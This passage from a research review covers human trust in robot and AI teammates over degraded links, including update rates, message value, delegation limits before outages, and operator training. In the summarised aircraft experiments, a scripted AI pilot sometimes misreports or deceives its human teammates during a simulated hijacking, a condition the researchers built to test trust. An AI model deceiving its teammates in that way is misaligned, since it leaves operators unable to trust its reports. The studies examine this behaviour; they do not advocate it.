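Asking for trust ratings during a search interrupts it, so Webb and colleagues looked for signs of trust in how people moved. They tracked each participant and both robots with ultrasound beacons, and calculated how closely the person's speed followed a robot's when they were within two metres of each other. In the outage group, people whose movements fell further out of step with the blue robot after the outage also lost more trust (correlation −0.65, p = 0.04). The correlation for the red robot was weaker and not significant,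 and there was no correlation for either robot in the group with a working link. With about ten people per group and four correlations tested, one significant result is weak evidence. The method also requires the person and the robot to be in the same place, so most teams on a poor link can't use it.

### Sparse updates from unchanged robots

A link can deteriorate without failing. *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli, 2021) tested this with pairs of students who directed nine simulated robots through a web browser. The robots had to push two large and four small objects into a goal area. Each pair had eight minutes and could score up to eight points.

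In the first part of the study, 28 people used a good link. Half of them worked in pairs and did the task once with each of four displays. One showed no extra information, one showed each robot's direction and current task beside it, one summarised all the robots and objects in panels at the edge of the screen, and one combined the previous two. Reported trust was highest with the combined display and lowest with no extra information. The other 14 compared ways of working with their partner. Depending on the condition, they could talk, see each other's commands on the screen, do both, or do neither. Trust was highest with both and lowest with neither.

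Scores did not differ significantly in either comparison. Patel and colleagues attribute this to practice, since the pairs improved with each attempt whichever display they used. Most pairs also finished before time ran out, which left little room for a better display to raise the score. The paper gives identical test results for the scores in the two comparisons, which suggests a copying error in one of them. These results add to the evidence from the previous sections that a display can raise trust without a visible gain in performance, but they cannot show whether the extra trust was justified.

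For the second part, 20 new participants first did a shorter version of the task alone, with their screens updating at different rates. Less frequent updates slowed them down and raised their workload. They waited longer between commands, much like operators who use a move-and-wait strategy to steer over a slow link, but did not send significantly fewer commands. Two people gave up at update intervals of 2 and 2.5 seconds, and some reported slight headaches and tired eyes.

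Patel and colleagues then formed ten pairs from the same people and gave each person an update every 0.25 or every 2.25 seconds. The robots' programming and the task did not change. Even if the data took no time to travel, a picture updated every 2.25 seconds would be about 1.1 seconds old on average, compared with about 0.1 seconds for one updated every 0.25 seconds. Pairs were slowest when both partners had the longer interval and fastest when both had the shorter one.

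Participants rated competence, predictability, reliability, faith, accuracy and overall trust after each session, and all six ratings followed the same order:

1. Both partners had frequent updates.
2. The person had frequent updates and the partner had sparse ones.
3. The person had sparse updates and the partner had frequent ones.
4. Both partners had sparse updates.

The differences were highly significant, but the paper reports only the order of the ratings, not their size. It describes the questionnaire as a measure of trust in the interface. An interface that shows an old picture deserves less trust, so participants may have judged it correctly. The results would be more worrying if participants had concluded that the robots were less competent, since the robots worked equally well with both interfaces. The questionnaire cannot separate trust in the interface from trust in the robots,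 because participants knew the robots only through the interface.

### Partners with unequal links

The second and third positions in that order are the two partners in a team with unequal links. The partner with frequent updates and the partner with sparse ones gave significantly different ratings for overall trust and for four of the five other trust items. They also differed in how good they thought their information was, how much spare attention they had, and how well they knew what the robots were doing. Partners with equal links did not differ significantly on any of these, even when both links were poor.

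The partners still understood each other's intentions about equally well. Patel and colleagues attributed this to the voice channel, which worked perfectly throughout. In the field, the voice channel may fail along with the data link, a case they left to future research.

When one operator has a better link than another, a technical problem can turn into a disagreement between them. Suppose one operator sees that a robot is stuck against a wall, while her partner's last picture shows it moving freely. She orders it to back up, and he thinks she is interfering with a working robot. He may also defend the robot's record, since its failures have not appeared on his screen. If each could see how old the other's picture was, they would at least know whose view to prefer.

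The 20 people disagreed about who should have the worse link. Ten wanted the better one for themselves. Five preferred the worse one, either to spare their partner or because they thought they could handle it better. Four wanted equal links, even if both were poor, so they could share the work evenly. One liked sparse updates because they left more time to think, as some participants did in the experiments on slow advice.

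It isn't clear whether the better-connected partner did more of the work. In one of the paper's comparisons, people with the better link sent the most commands, but in another there was no difference between the partners. A team that can choose should probably give the better link to whoever has to intervene fastest, but the study did not test how to assign links.

### Sending information before anyone asks

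When conditions get worse, teammates can help one another by sending information before anyone asks for it. Researchers call this *anticipatory pushing*. For example, a navigator might tell a pilot the speed limit at the next waypoint while the aircraft is still approaching it. Anticipatory pushing is attractive on a slow link because it avoids a question-and-answer exchange, but the sender must know what the other person will need.

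In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, a 2021 aircraft experiment, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues counted such messages in 30 teams. Each team had a human navigator, a human photographer and an AI pilot, played by a hidden experimenter following a script. The first mission ran normally, and the next four included failures. In some cases, flight displays lost information, the chat between the photographer and the pilot stopped working in one direction, or all the screens gradually went dark. In others, the AI pilot answered messages wrongly, or hijackers took over the aircraft while the pilot gave deceptive replies.

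People pushed more information to each other in the missions with failures, and the navigator also pushed more to the AI pilot. The photographer's messages to the pilot increased too, though not quite significantly (p = 0.060). Trust in the AI pilot still fell. Bhatti and colleagues write in their abstract that pushing towards the AI decreased, but they describe an increase in their results and discussion. They are also inconsistent about trust between the humans, writing in the discussion that it tended to rise but in the results that the navigator trusted the photographer less during failures.

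People sent more unprompted messages to a pilot they trusted less, which suggests that the number of such messages is a poor measure of trust in an AI teammate. The pilot could not fly to the next target without the navigator's information, so the navigator had to send it, and may have sent more because the pilot seemed confused. The pilot never volunteered information because its script did not allow it. Bhatti and colleagues did not test whether an AI system that volunteers useful information would keep more trust.

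The missions with failures always came last, so practice may explain some of the extra messages. Because the analysis combined all the failures, it does not isolate the effect of the broken chat link.

A related experiment gives some evidence that people distinguish between a failing teammate and failing equipment. Cohen, Demir and colleagues studied 22 teams in *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021), apparently the same teams whose trust in a simulated pilot fell over ten missions. They cite an earlier analysis by Demir and colleagues that linked the fall to the pilot's own failures and not to failures of the displays. If that is right, people did not blame the pilot for a faulty screen. But nearly every mission contained one failure of each kind, so the experiment could not show how trust would have changed with only one.

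### A robot that could not make out what people said

The messages in Heron and Lau's 2026 study reached the robot, but it often failed to understand them. Twenty-nine people each worked alone with a small talking robot that had no hidden operator. They had to work out who had taken a laboratory robot, first by asking yes-or-no questions about 24 suspects and then by searching technical logs. One version of the talking robot offered help and encouragement when a person seemed to be struggling. The other mostly answered questions and checked in after long silences.

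The failures occurred because speech recognition sometimes turned what people said into fragments the robot could not use. This affected more than 60% of exchanges in five sessions, which Heron and Lau excluded from their main analysis. Many participants were not native English speakers, and the researchers had noticed before some sessions that communication was difficult.

In the other 24 sessions, about a quarter of the exchanges still broke down. People trusted the supportive robot more, by 67 points to 39 on a questionnaire about how the interaction felt and by 77 to 59 on one about how well the robot performed. They did not solve significantly more of the task with it, so the higher scores are not evidence that their trust was better calibrated.

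When Heron and Lau added the five failed sessions and adjusted for differences between participants, the supportive robot's advantage shrank by about half, from roughly 15 points to 7 on the first questionnaire and from 13 to 7 on the second. With the failed sessions included, the data were also compatible with no advantage. This makes sense because a robot has to follow the conversation to tell what kind of support a person needs.

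Heron and Lau also suggest that breakdowns affect people's feelings of trust more than their judgement of the robot's reliability. In their model, as breakdowns became more common, the supportive robot's advantage shrank faster on the questionnaire about feelings of trust than on the one about reliability. But the estimates are so uncertain that either advantage could have grown instead, and their ranges overlap almost completely, so the idea would need testing in a larger study.

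### Trusting the teammate and trusting the link

These experiments interrupted different parts of the path between a person and an AI teammate:

| Study | What failed | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milivojevic and colleagues | The network, as staged by hidden operators | The robots | Lower trust than with a working link |
| Patel and colleagues | The network, through sparse screen updates | The interface | Lower trust |
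| Bhatti and colleagues | Automation (displays and screens), one chat link and the AI pilot itself | Each teammate | Lower trust in the AI pilot |
| Heron and Lau | Speech recognition in the robot's own software | The robot | Less benefit from a supportive manner |

Speech recognition belongs to the AI system, so people who trusted Heron and Lau's robot less because it misheard them were judging their teammate. A network does not belong to the robot at its far end. A person who trusts the robot less after an outage may be drawing the wrong conclusion about the robot and the right one about the two together. Help arrives only if both work:

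chance that help arrives = chance that the call gets through × chance that the robot does the task once called

Two very different robots can therefore leave the same impression. These figures are invented:

| | Call gets through | Robot does the task once called | Help arrives | Success on a task that needs no contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 70% | 95% | 66.5% | 95% |
| Robot B | 95% | 70% | 66.5% | 70% |

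An operator who sees only whether help came has no reason to prefer either robot. But she could safely send robot A on a long survey out of contact, where its poor link would not matter, while robot B would fail such a survey almost a third of the time. If she blames robot A for its link's failures, she will keep it close by and underuse it. She will rely too much on robot B as soon as the connection improves if she blames the link for B's mistakes.

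Too much trust in the link is also dangerous. An operator may let a robot start a risky job because she expects to be able to stop it. If the link fails when she needs to send the stop command, she can't stop the robot, even if she judged it accurately.

None of the four studies in the first table asked people to rate the link and the AI system separately. In their paper on movement, Webb and colleagues similarly recommend separating trust in one robot from trust in the robots as a group. For a team on a poor link, researchers could ask people how likely a message is to reach the robot within the next ten minutes, and how likely the robot is to do the job if the message arrives. They could then check the first answer against the message log and the second against the robot's own record, once someone recovers it.

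## What should an AI teammate send when it can send little?

A robot that can report only a few lines an hour has to leave nearly everything out. A message is worth sending if it is expected to improve the team's decisions enough to justify the bandwidth it uses, the time it takes to arrive and the interruption to its reader. The robot should therefore send information that would change what the operator does, which is often much less than she would like to know.

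### What a message is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an underwater vehicle has developed a fault. The team loses 100 if the vehicle has a fault and the crew doesn't recall it, and loses 20 if the crew recalls it. Without news, the crew does best to leave the vehicle at work, which loses 10 on average. If a status message were always right, the crew could recall the vehicle only when it had a fault. The team would then lose 20 one time in ten, or 2 on average, so the message is worth 8.

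If *p* is the chance of a fault, the value of a perfect message is

value = min(100*p*, 20) − 20*p*

The first term is the average loss from the better choice without news, and the second is the loss with it.

| Chance of a fault | Loss if the crew leaves it out | Loss if the crew recalls it | Loss with a perfect message | Value of the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 20 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 2 | 8 |
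| 20% | 20 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 30% | 30 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 90% | 90 | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The message is worth most when the chance of a fault is 20%, because the crew then has no reason to prefer either choice. It is worth little at 2% or 90%, because the crew would probably choose correctly without it. If sending it delays a survey image worth 3 and takes up attention worth 1, the vehicle should send it at a 10% chance of a fault but not at 2%. The message is worth nothing at any probability if it arrives too late for a recall.

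Real fault detectors make mistakes, which lowers the value of an alert further. Suppose an alert catches 90% of faults but also goes off in 10% of cases without a fault. At a 10% chance of a fault, a crew that recalls the vehicle on every alert loses 4.6 on average, so the alert is worth 5.4. At a 2% chance, the probability of a fault after an alert is about 16%, below the 20% at which a recall becomes worthwhile. The crew should then leave the vehicle out whether or not the alert goes off, so the alert is worth nothing to them.

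### Keeping quiet when teammates can manage

The sum gets harder when several teammates are acting on different information. Unhelkar and Shah (2016), in *ConTaCT*, describe a method for robots that are rushing to a casualty with a partly wrong map. Alongside its own map, each robot keeps an estimate of every teammate's map, position and plan. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates its own map from what it can see nearby and from any messages.
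2. It works out what its teammates have probably seen and where they are probably going.
3. If it has seen something new, it estimates the team's reward for keeping its plan, for changing its plan silently, and for changing its plan and telling everyone.
4. It picks the best of the three. If they tie, it prefers to keep its plan, and it sends a message only as a last resort.

If a robot changes its plan without telling its teammates, they may coordinate poorly, but telling them uses limited bandwidth. When rubble blocks only its own route, the robot can go round without sending a message. But if three teammates are about to enter the blocked corridor, a message may save them all a detour.

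Unhelkar and Shah tested the method in simulation, where a rescue succeeded only if every robot reached the casualty before a deadline. They compared it with robots that never communicated and with robots that could use new information only after sharing it. These are the results for five robots on a 10 × 10 grid, with no charge for messages:

| Rule | Successful rescues out of 50 | Messages in all 50 trials |
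|---|---|---|
| ConTaCT | 35 | 43 |
| Share before using | 39 | 112 |
| Never communicate | 26 | 0 |

Unhelkar and Shah call the difference between 35 and 39 marginal. Fifty trials are too few to tell whether it is real, but four more failed rescues would be a lot to accept in exchange for sending fewer messages. With two robots on a 5 × 5 grid and five robots on a 25 × 25 grid, ConTaCT succeeded no more often than robots that never communicated, so the benefit of messages depended heavily on the situation.

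The method also assumes that every robot knows exactly how its teammates plan. People are much harder to predict, and none took part in the experiment. Lost messages would also cause trouble, because the sender would still assume that its teammates had received them.

### Planning around a person

A robot working with a person has to infer the person's plan. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) presents CommPlan, a method that infers the person's plan while choosing both the robot's movements and its messages. In the paper's experiment, a person made sandwiches while a robot arm poured juice, and the two could not use the same work station at once.

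The developer gives CommPlan five inputs: a model of the task, a list of possible messages, the penalty for sending one, a model of how the person chooses what to do next, and the chance that the person will answer a question. The robot then estimates which station the person is heading for. Every 0.3 seconds, it compares the expected results of moving, waiting, stating its own intention, asking where the person is going, or asking them to use a particular station.

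The cost of a message stands for the interruption. It is highest just after the previous message and falls over the next three seconds:

cost = 15^(1 − *t*/3)

Here *t* is the number of seconds since the last message. The cost is 15 immediately after a message, about 3.9 after a second and a half, and 1 from three seconds onwards. A second message straight after the first is therefore worth sending only if its expected benefit is large.

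Fifteen people each worked with three versions of the robot. The team's average score, where closer to zero is better, was −236 with CommPlan, −292 with a silent robot and −312 with a robot that followed handwritten rules about when to speak. CommPlan's advantage came from choosing more useful messages and better moments to send them. It sent more messages than the handwritten rules did, 5.4 per session compared with 4.4. Completion times and questionnaire answers did not differ significantly between the versions.

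This evidence concerns team performance over a perfect link, in a room where both partners could see the whole task. A three-second pause between messages would make little difference if each took ten minutes to arrive. On a slow link, the planner would also have to consider whether a message would arrive in time to change what the person did.

### When should it ask a question?

Sometimes the best use of the link is to ask the person for information. *HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) tested a planning method for this with a simulated drone hunting a moving target. A person watched camera views of the area and sketched landmarks on a map. The drone could then ask about those landmarks, for example whether the target was north of the farm.

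The planner starts with an estimate of where the target might be, how often the person is likely to answer, and how often the answers are likely to be right. Catching the target adds 100 points to its score, and asking a question subtracts 1. The drone simulates combinations of moves and questions, chooses the most promising, and uses any answer to update its estimate by Bayes' rule. If we ignore the planner's discount for later rewards, a question is worth asking when it should raise the chance of a catch by more than one percentage point.

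Thirty-six people tried three ways of working with the drone. It caught the target in 78% of runs when people could only answer its questions, 89% when they could only volunteer information, and 97% when they could do both. The drone succeeded in just under half of 40 runs when it worked alone. People answered only 57% of its questions on average, and some said they had trouble noticing them. Those who gave more accurate information tended to catch the target sooner, but answering more questions made no clear difference.

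The data from Burks and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that the drone's questions increased trust. Average trust was 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 7 when information went both ways and about 3.5 when people could only volunteer it, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.07). People also reported more trust after faster catches, so they may have been responding to success. The researchers did not measure whether people's trust was calibrated.

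The link worked well throughout the simulations, but delay would have made the answers less useful. The target averaged 20 metres per second on roads, and the drone had to come within 75 metres to catch it, so an answer that was four seconds old could be wrong by 80 metres. "North of the farm" might still be useful after four seconds, but probably not after a minute. A planner for slow links should value a question less the longer its answer will take to arrive.

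A robot can avoid waiting for an answer by announcing its next action and going ahead unless someone objects. In *Plan or not* (2014), 19 students each supervised a simulated search robot while solving puzzles. One version of the robot highlighted its next planned action and carried it out if the student did nothing for ten seconds. The other version waited for instructions, and teams using it did no better than a planning robot working alone.

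The ten-second rule would fail on an underwater link with seven seconds of latency each way, because even an instant objection would reach the robot 14 seconds after its announcement. The waiting time has to cover the delay in both directions and the time the operator needs to decide. During an outage, no waiting time is long enough, and the robot must not treat silence as consent unless the team agreed to that beforehand.

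### What to send first

Telling teammates what you are about to do can be more useful than telling them what you have done. Jiang and Obst (2026), in *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams*, tested this with simulated warehouse robots. Each robot went to the nearest job that it could do and believed to be free. In one condition, four robots had to finish 12 jobs within a time limit. They succeeded in 13% of trials when they announced only finished jobs, and in 98% when they also announced which jobs they were taking on or giving up. When robots announced only finished jobs, a teammate had often already set out for a job by the time it was reported finished.

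With eight robots and 24 jobs, success rose from 1% to 96%. In a further test of 3,000 trials, robots that broadcast everything they knew at every step succeeded 99.1% of the time. Robots that sent almost all their claims and completion reports succeeded 96.3% of the time, with about 0.5% as much traffic. When only one robot could do each job, sending nothing worked as well as broadcasting everything.

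Timing mattered as well as content, because a claim is of little use if it arrives after a teammate has set off. In another test, Jiang and Obst limited how much each robot could send at a time, which held some messages back. The success rate fell to between 2% and 11%, although average traffic was only about 10% to 23% lower.

In a human-AI team, the equivalent would be a robot reporting "searching the east corridor next" before "west corridor finished". But the simulated robots always respected one another's claims. A person who doubts the robot may search the east corridor anyway, and the experiment did not measure how often people would do that.

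An AI teammate should usually send exceptions before routine status, because exceptions are more likely to change a decision. *MIRIAM* (Hastie, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes a chat assistant that works this way for people who supervise underwater and other remote vehicles. It sends unprompted warnings about faults, critically low batteries and changed objectives, and pins the most serious ones to the screen. The operator can ask for everything else, such as progress or arrival times.

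One exception that is easy to overlook is when the AI system runs into a problem it can't handle. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes a rule that decision aids must notify the operator when this happens, so that she can supply missing data or try something else. The system can follow this rule only if it recognises its own limits, which the National Academies committee considered an unsolved problem.

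A vehicle that reports only exceptions can mislead its crew, because silence could mean that all is well or that a warning failed to arrive. Suppose the chance of a fault is 30%, half of all faults disable the transmitter, and the link loses 30% of messages. Then only 35% of faults will produce a warning that reaches the crew. If the crew hears nothing, the chance of a fault is still about 22%, so in the earlier example they should recall the vehicle. A short, regular "still working" message would help them distinguish a working vehicle from a missing warning.

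Jiang and Obst found a similar benefit from repetition. When their simulated link lost 10% of messages and had a longer delay, robots succeeded in 92% of trials if they sent each claim once, and in 96% if claims expired unless regularly repeated. Letting claims expire without regular reminders lowered success to 89%.

Departures from an agreed plan also take little bandwidth to send. If both sides have the plan, the vehicle can send "skipping line 7, strong current" and leave out the 30 lines it will survey as planned. Unhelkar and Shah suggest doing the same with maps, with a robot sending only what differs from the version its teammates already have.

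Even a short message should include the AI's uncertainty as a number, which takes only a few characters. The crew in the earlier example should recall the vehicle if the chance of a fault is above 20%. They can make that decision from "fault 35% likely" but not from "possible fault". The number also lets them weigh factors the vehicle may not have data on, such as a storm that will make recovery harder in an hour.

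Researchers have tested some of these recommendations on trust or reliance, but only over good links:

| Recommendation | Closest evidence | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Send warnings before routine status | The design of MIRIAM | Nothing directly; engineering judgement |
| Report intentions early | Jiang and Obst, simulated robots | Task success |
| Admit when a problem is too hard | *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* | Nothing directly; engineering requirement |
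| Include uncertainty | The experiments with a mission planner and with aircraft icing | Reliance, with gains in both; results elsewhere were mixed |
| Give a short reason | The experiments with a mission planner and a convoy | Reliance, with gains that depended on what people could already see |
| Ask for information and accept it unprompted | Burks and colleagues | Task success and trust, with no significant difference in trust |

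### Reasons that fit the link

A short written explanation takes up little bandwidth. At 10,000 bits per second, 200 characters take about 0.16 seconds to send. But written explanations are often hard to check, and explanations seem to improve people's reliance on an AI mainly when they make its answers easy to check. The evidence people would need for that, such as a photograph, is hard to send over a narrow link.

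In the earlier example of a vehicle's route advice, an operator who accepted the advice unchecked lost 6 minutes on average, while a picture of the obstacle let her check it in one minute. If the check catches every error and another route is ready, the picture saves her 5 minutes on average. A full one-megabyte photograph would take more than 13 minutes to arrive, so waiting for it would lose more time than it saves. A cropped 10-kilobyte version would take 8 seconds, so it is well worth waiting for if it still shows the obstacle.

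A common compromise is to send a short reason and provide detail on request. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review, cites search and rescue research in which explanations on demand improved situation awareness as much as frequent communication did. This evidence is second-hand and concerns situation awareness rather than calibrated trust, but it suggests that operators may lose little if the AI system waits for them to ask.

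Other research supports sending information before anyone asks. Butchibabu and colleagues (2016) cite earlier studies in which teams under growing time pressure worked faster when members anticipated what others needed than when they waited for requests. One of them, from 1999, also linked anticipating needs to fewer errors when the workload was heavy.

Latency helps determine whether the vehicle should send a full explanation at the start or only on request. Suppose an operator wants the full explanation for one decision in five. If she can have it within 14 seconds of asking, sending it only on request avoids four unnecessary explanations with little delay. If the answer takes 40 minutes, one decision in five has to wait that long or go ahead without it. The vehicle should then send more detail at the start, particularly before an expected outage, when the operator may not be able to ask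 at all. Limited bandwidth favors sending less, so when a link is both slow and low in bandwidth, the team has to choose which decisions deserve a full explanation.

### How old is the newest information?

The age of information, or the time since the newest message received was generated, depends on both how often the AI system generates updates and how long they take to arrive. Suppose a rover generates an update every 30 minutes and each takes 20 minutes to reach the operator. The 10:00 update arrives at 10:20 and remains the operator's newest information until the 10:30 update arrives at 10:50. The age therefore rises from 20 to 50 minutes between arrivals, averaging 35. If one update is lost, the age reaches 80 minutes before the next arrives.

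With an update every 10 minutes, the latest information the AI's teammates have would be between 20 and 30 minutes old. No schedule can bring that below 20 minutes, because each message takes that long to arrive.

More frequent updates can make the information older if the link can't keep up. Suppose each update takes 12 minutes to transmit and the rover generates one every 10. Each update then waits in the queue two minutes longer than the one before, and after five hours, new arrivals are about an hour older than they would have been without the queue. The rover can prevent this by deleting a waiting position report as soon as it has a newer one. It should keep waiting fault reports, because a new position doesn't make a fault any less important.

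The operator needs to know how much could have changed since a report was sent. A crater will have the same shape after 50 minutes, but a rover moving at 0.1 metres per second could be 300 metres away. "Within 300 metres of this point" is easier to act on than "50 minutes old". A display that translates age into possible change might also have helped in the convoy experiment, where people probably didn't know what to make of a fog report's age, but the experiment did not test this.

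### Marking what is only predicted

Between updates, a display can calculate where a vehicle should be. If an underwater vehicle is moving along a survey line at 1.5 metres per second and last reported ten minutes ago, it should be 900 metres further on. A current of up to 0.2 metres per second could have pushed it up to 120 metres from that point in any direction.

The display should show which of these facts came from the vehicle. It could show the last reported position as a solid symbol with the time of the report, and the predicted position as a hollow symbol inside a circle that grows until the next report. A dashed line could join the two. A text message can make the same distinction: "At marker 4 at 10:05. Should now be near marker 6." When a new report arrives, the old prediction should stay on the screen briefly so the operator can see how far off it was.

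Without these marks, a prediction can create unearned trust in the vehicle. A predicted symbol keeps moving smoothly along the survey line even if the vehicle has sunk. An operator who watches it reach the end may count a success that never happened, and a computer model that estimates her trust may count it too. Similarly, a display should not list a survey line as "complete" only because the vehicle has had enough time to finish it.

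Predictions can also save bandwidth. If the vehicle runs the same calculation as the operator's display, it can compare the predicted position with its actual one and report only when they differ by more than, say, 100 metres. The operator should confirm each correction, because if one is lost, the vehicle will wrongly treat her display as up to date. Regular "still working" messages remain necessary for the same reason as before.

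### Reports from underwater vehicles

MIRIAM combines several of these ideas. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018) describes a version for underwater vehicles whose messages travel by sound and may pass through a relay. The operator types questions in a chat window beside a chart that shows each vehicle's predicted path. In one example, two vehicles share a mission to survey two areas and revisit two targets. The developers used a simulator while building the system.

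MIRIAM regularly collects data from the vehicles' control software and stores it in a database, which it searches when the operator asks a question. If the database is on the ship, MIRIAM can answer without using the acoustic link. But an instant answer looks current, even if the vehicle position it gives comes from a report that is ten minutes old. The reply should therefore include the time of that report.

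The assistant can also explain some of a vehicle's behaviour, using a model of how the control software makes decisions. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020) summarises earlier tests in which these explanations "marginally improved" operators' understanding of what the vehicles were doing and how they worked. Earlier research also linked using chat and chart together to better situation awareness. These results are encouraging for conversational reporting, but they don't show whether operators relied on the vehicles more appropriately.

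### Robots that carry messages out of a tunnel

Rock blocks radio signals, so robots exploring a cave may be able to communicate only when they are close together. In *FlyKites* (2025), by Zhang, Tian and colleagues, the robots therefore carry information to one another and to the operator. Pairs of robots meet at an agreed time and place, where they merge their maps, plan which areas to explore next and arrange another meeting.

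The operator sets a maximum time between visits, and at least one robot must return to her before that time runs out. Whenever two robots meet, they check whether either could still reach her on time after their next meeting. If not, one of them adds a trip back to its plan. The returning robot brings the merged map, news of the other robots and any requests for help.

Some requests need a live connection, such as those from a robot that is stuck or can't identify an object. Other robots then form a chain of relays between it and the operator. In one hardware test, two robots relayed live video to the operator while she drove a third to push open a door. The planner chooses the relay positions and assigns robots to them so that the chain is ready as soon as possible, while the remaining robots continue exploring. Live video takes several robots away from their work, so the team uses it only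 when someone needs it.

Routine reports also take time away from exploring. If a robot needs three minutes to reach the operator and three to get back, a visit every ten minutes takes up six of those ten minutes. A 30-minute limit would free most of that time, but a request for help could wait much longer. To choose sensibly between these limits, the operator needs some idea of how often the robots will need her. Zhang and colleagues designed the method to map the area and complete the requested help as quickly as possible, and it does not model how much the operator trusts the robots.

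The operator's information can be older than the limit on time between visits, because robots pass maps to one another before one reaches her. Suppose one robot passes its map to a second at 10:00, the second passes it to a third at 10:08, and the third reaches the operator at 10:14. Her newest information about the first robot is then 14 minutes old, even if some robot has visited her every ten minutes. Her map should therefore show a separate age for each robot and each part of the cave, since the areas furthest from her will often be the most out of date.

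## What should be agreed before contact is lost and explained after it returns?

While an AI system is out of contact, its teammates can't ask why it changed course or tell it to stop, so they have to interpret its silence using what they learned beforehand. For example, a crew may mistake an underwater vehicle's early return for a breakdown if they don't know that it turns back when it loses track of its position. Explaining this before departure also lets the crew change the plan while they still can.

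### What to settle before departure

The Eurasia Review opinion article *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* argues that permission to act alone should be more precise than "continue unless someone objects" and should set *delegation limits*, which define what the AI system may do without asking. For a spacecraft, the article suggests limits on where it may go, what kinds of action it may take and which reserves it must leave alone, and a list of decisions that need new approval. The spacecraft must be able to check each limit against its own data, so a limit should be worded as "keep at least 30% of the battery" rather than "be careful with power".

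The team also has to rank its goals, so that the AI system can drop the least important ones when it can't finish everything. Very narrow limits can make the system miss unexpected opportunities. A rover allowed to photograph only the targets on its list will miss a dust devil that disappears before Earth can reply. The article recommends approving some kinds of opportunity in advance, along with the resources the spacecraft may use for them.

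The right response to losing contact depends on what the AI system is doing. A rover can usually stop and wait, but a capsule re-entering the atmosphere can't. In April 2026, NASA's Orion spacecraft lost contact with Earth for about 40 minutes while it was behind the Moon, and again four days later when plasma surrounded it during re-entry. Mission planners can predict outages like these and prepare for each one separately.

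An invented mission shows how these decisions fit together. A ship's crew is sending an underwater vehicle to map the seabed beneath floating ice. The vehicle will leave acoustic range at 08:30 and should be back in range by 14:00. At the briefing, the crew settles the following:

| Question | Decision |
|---|---|
| What are the goals? | Map the deep channel first, then as many of the ten other survey lines as possible. |
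| What may the vehicle do without asking? | Skip or reorder lines and slow down. It may not go more than 10 km under the ice, or use the last 30% of its battery except to return. |
| What does it do without contact? | Continue the survey. If its position becomes uncertain by more than 200 metres, it returns along its outward track. It never surfaces under the ice. |
| When does silence become an alarm? | The crew listens with a second receiver from 14:00 and starts a search at 14:30. |
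| Who decides when contact returns? | The survey chief. The vehicle waits at the ice edge and carries out no stored commands until she confirms them. |

### When does silence become an alarm?

The crew can calculate the alarm time from earlier dives. Suppose the vehicle gets into trouble and fails to return in 5% of dives like this one. When it does return, it is back in range by 14:00 in 80% of cases, by 14:30 in 95% and by 15:00 in 99%. If the crew has heard nothing by a given time, then

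chance of trouble = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × share of safe returns that come later)

| Still silent at | Safe returns that come later | Chance of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 20% | 21% |
| 14:30 | 5% | 51% |
| 15:00 | 1% | 84% |

If a search uses 10 units of resources and finding a vehicle in trouble saves 20 on average, the search is worth starting once the chance of trouble passes 50%, at about 14:30. The crew can start listening with a second receiver at 14:00 because that uses almost no resources.

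The alarm time also depends on the delegation limits. If the crew lets the vehicle spend an extra half hour inspecting unexpected objects, more of its safe returns will be late, and silence at 14:30 will be weaker evidence of trouble. If the crew widens the limits without setting a later alarm, they may search for a vehicle that is following their instructions.

### Training people for failures

People may need to practise working with a fallible AI teammate as well as hear about its limits. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, compared three kinds of training in a simulated drone task. Their 30 teams of three, each with a hidden experimenter as the AI pilot, were apparently the same ones in which Bhatti and colleagues counted unprompted messages. Ten teams received each kind of training, which combined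 a slideshow with a 40-minute practice mission:

- *Control training* taught the basic task.
- *Coordination training* also encouraged people to share information promptly. In the practice mission, the pilot set an example by sending or requesting essential information after 20 seconds instead of 60.
- *Calibration training* warned people that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. In the practice mission, it answered late, and a researcher told them to repeat the message because it might be malfunctioning.

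Each team then flew five missions. The last four had two failures each, most lasting seven minutes. Some were equipment failures, including the missing flight data, broken chat link and blank screens described earlier. Others were failures by the pilot, which misunderstood messages, flew at the wrong speed and altitude, or deceived its teammates during the simulated cyber-attack. Johnson and colleagues excluded one failure that combined both kinds.

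| Outcome | Coordination training compared with control | Calibration training compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | Better | No significant difference |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Better | No significant difference |
| Information sent per request | More | No significant difference |
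| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No significant difference | Higher |
| Eight-item questionnaire on trust in the pilot | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures, but it helped with the pilot's failures instead. They suggest that equipment failures required people to find new routes for information, such as passing messages through the navigator when the photographer's chat failed. The training had only made people quicker at their usual exchanges. Teams that expect to lose contact should therefore probably rehearse losing it. The result for information sent per request should be read with some caution, because the published statistics would fit 33 teams, not 30.

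Calibration training kept trust higher, but nobody compared trust with the pilot's actual reliability, so this doesn't show that the training improved calibration. The training was meant to lower expectations at the start, yet the groups differed significantly only after the last mission. By then the pilot had failed repeatedly, so the lower trust in the other groups may have been more accurate. Participants also had no other way to fly the aircraft, so even well-calibrated trust could hardly have changed whether they relied on the pilot.

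### Robots that assess their own competence

Training gives people a general idea of what an AI system can do, but before an outage they need to know how it is likely to perform on the next task. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested robots' reports of how well they expected to perform with 155 people online. Each person guided simulated robots across a grid and could switch at any time between driving and letting the robot drive. Falling into a crater ended the task, and debris could push a robot off course when it was driving itself.

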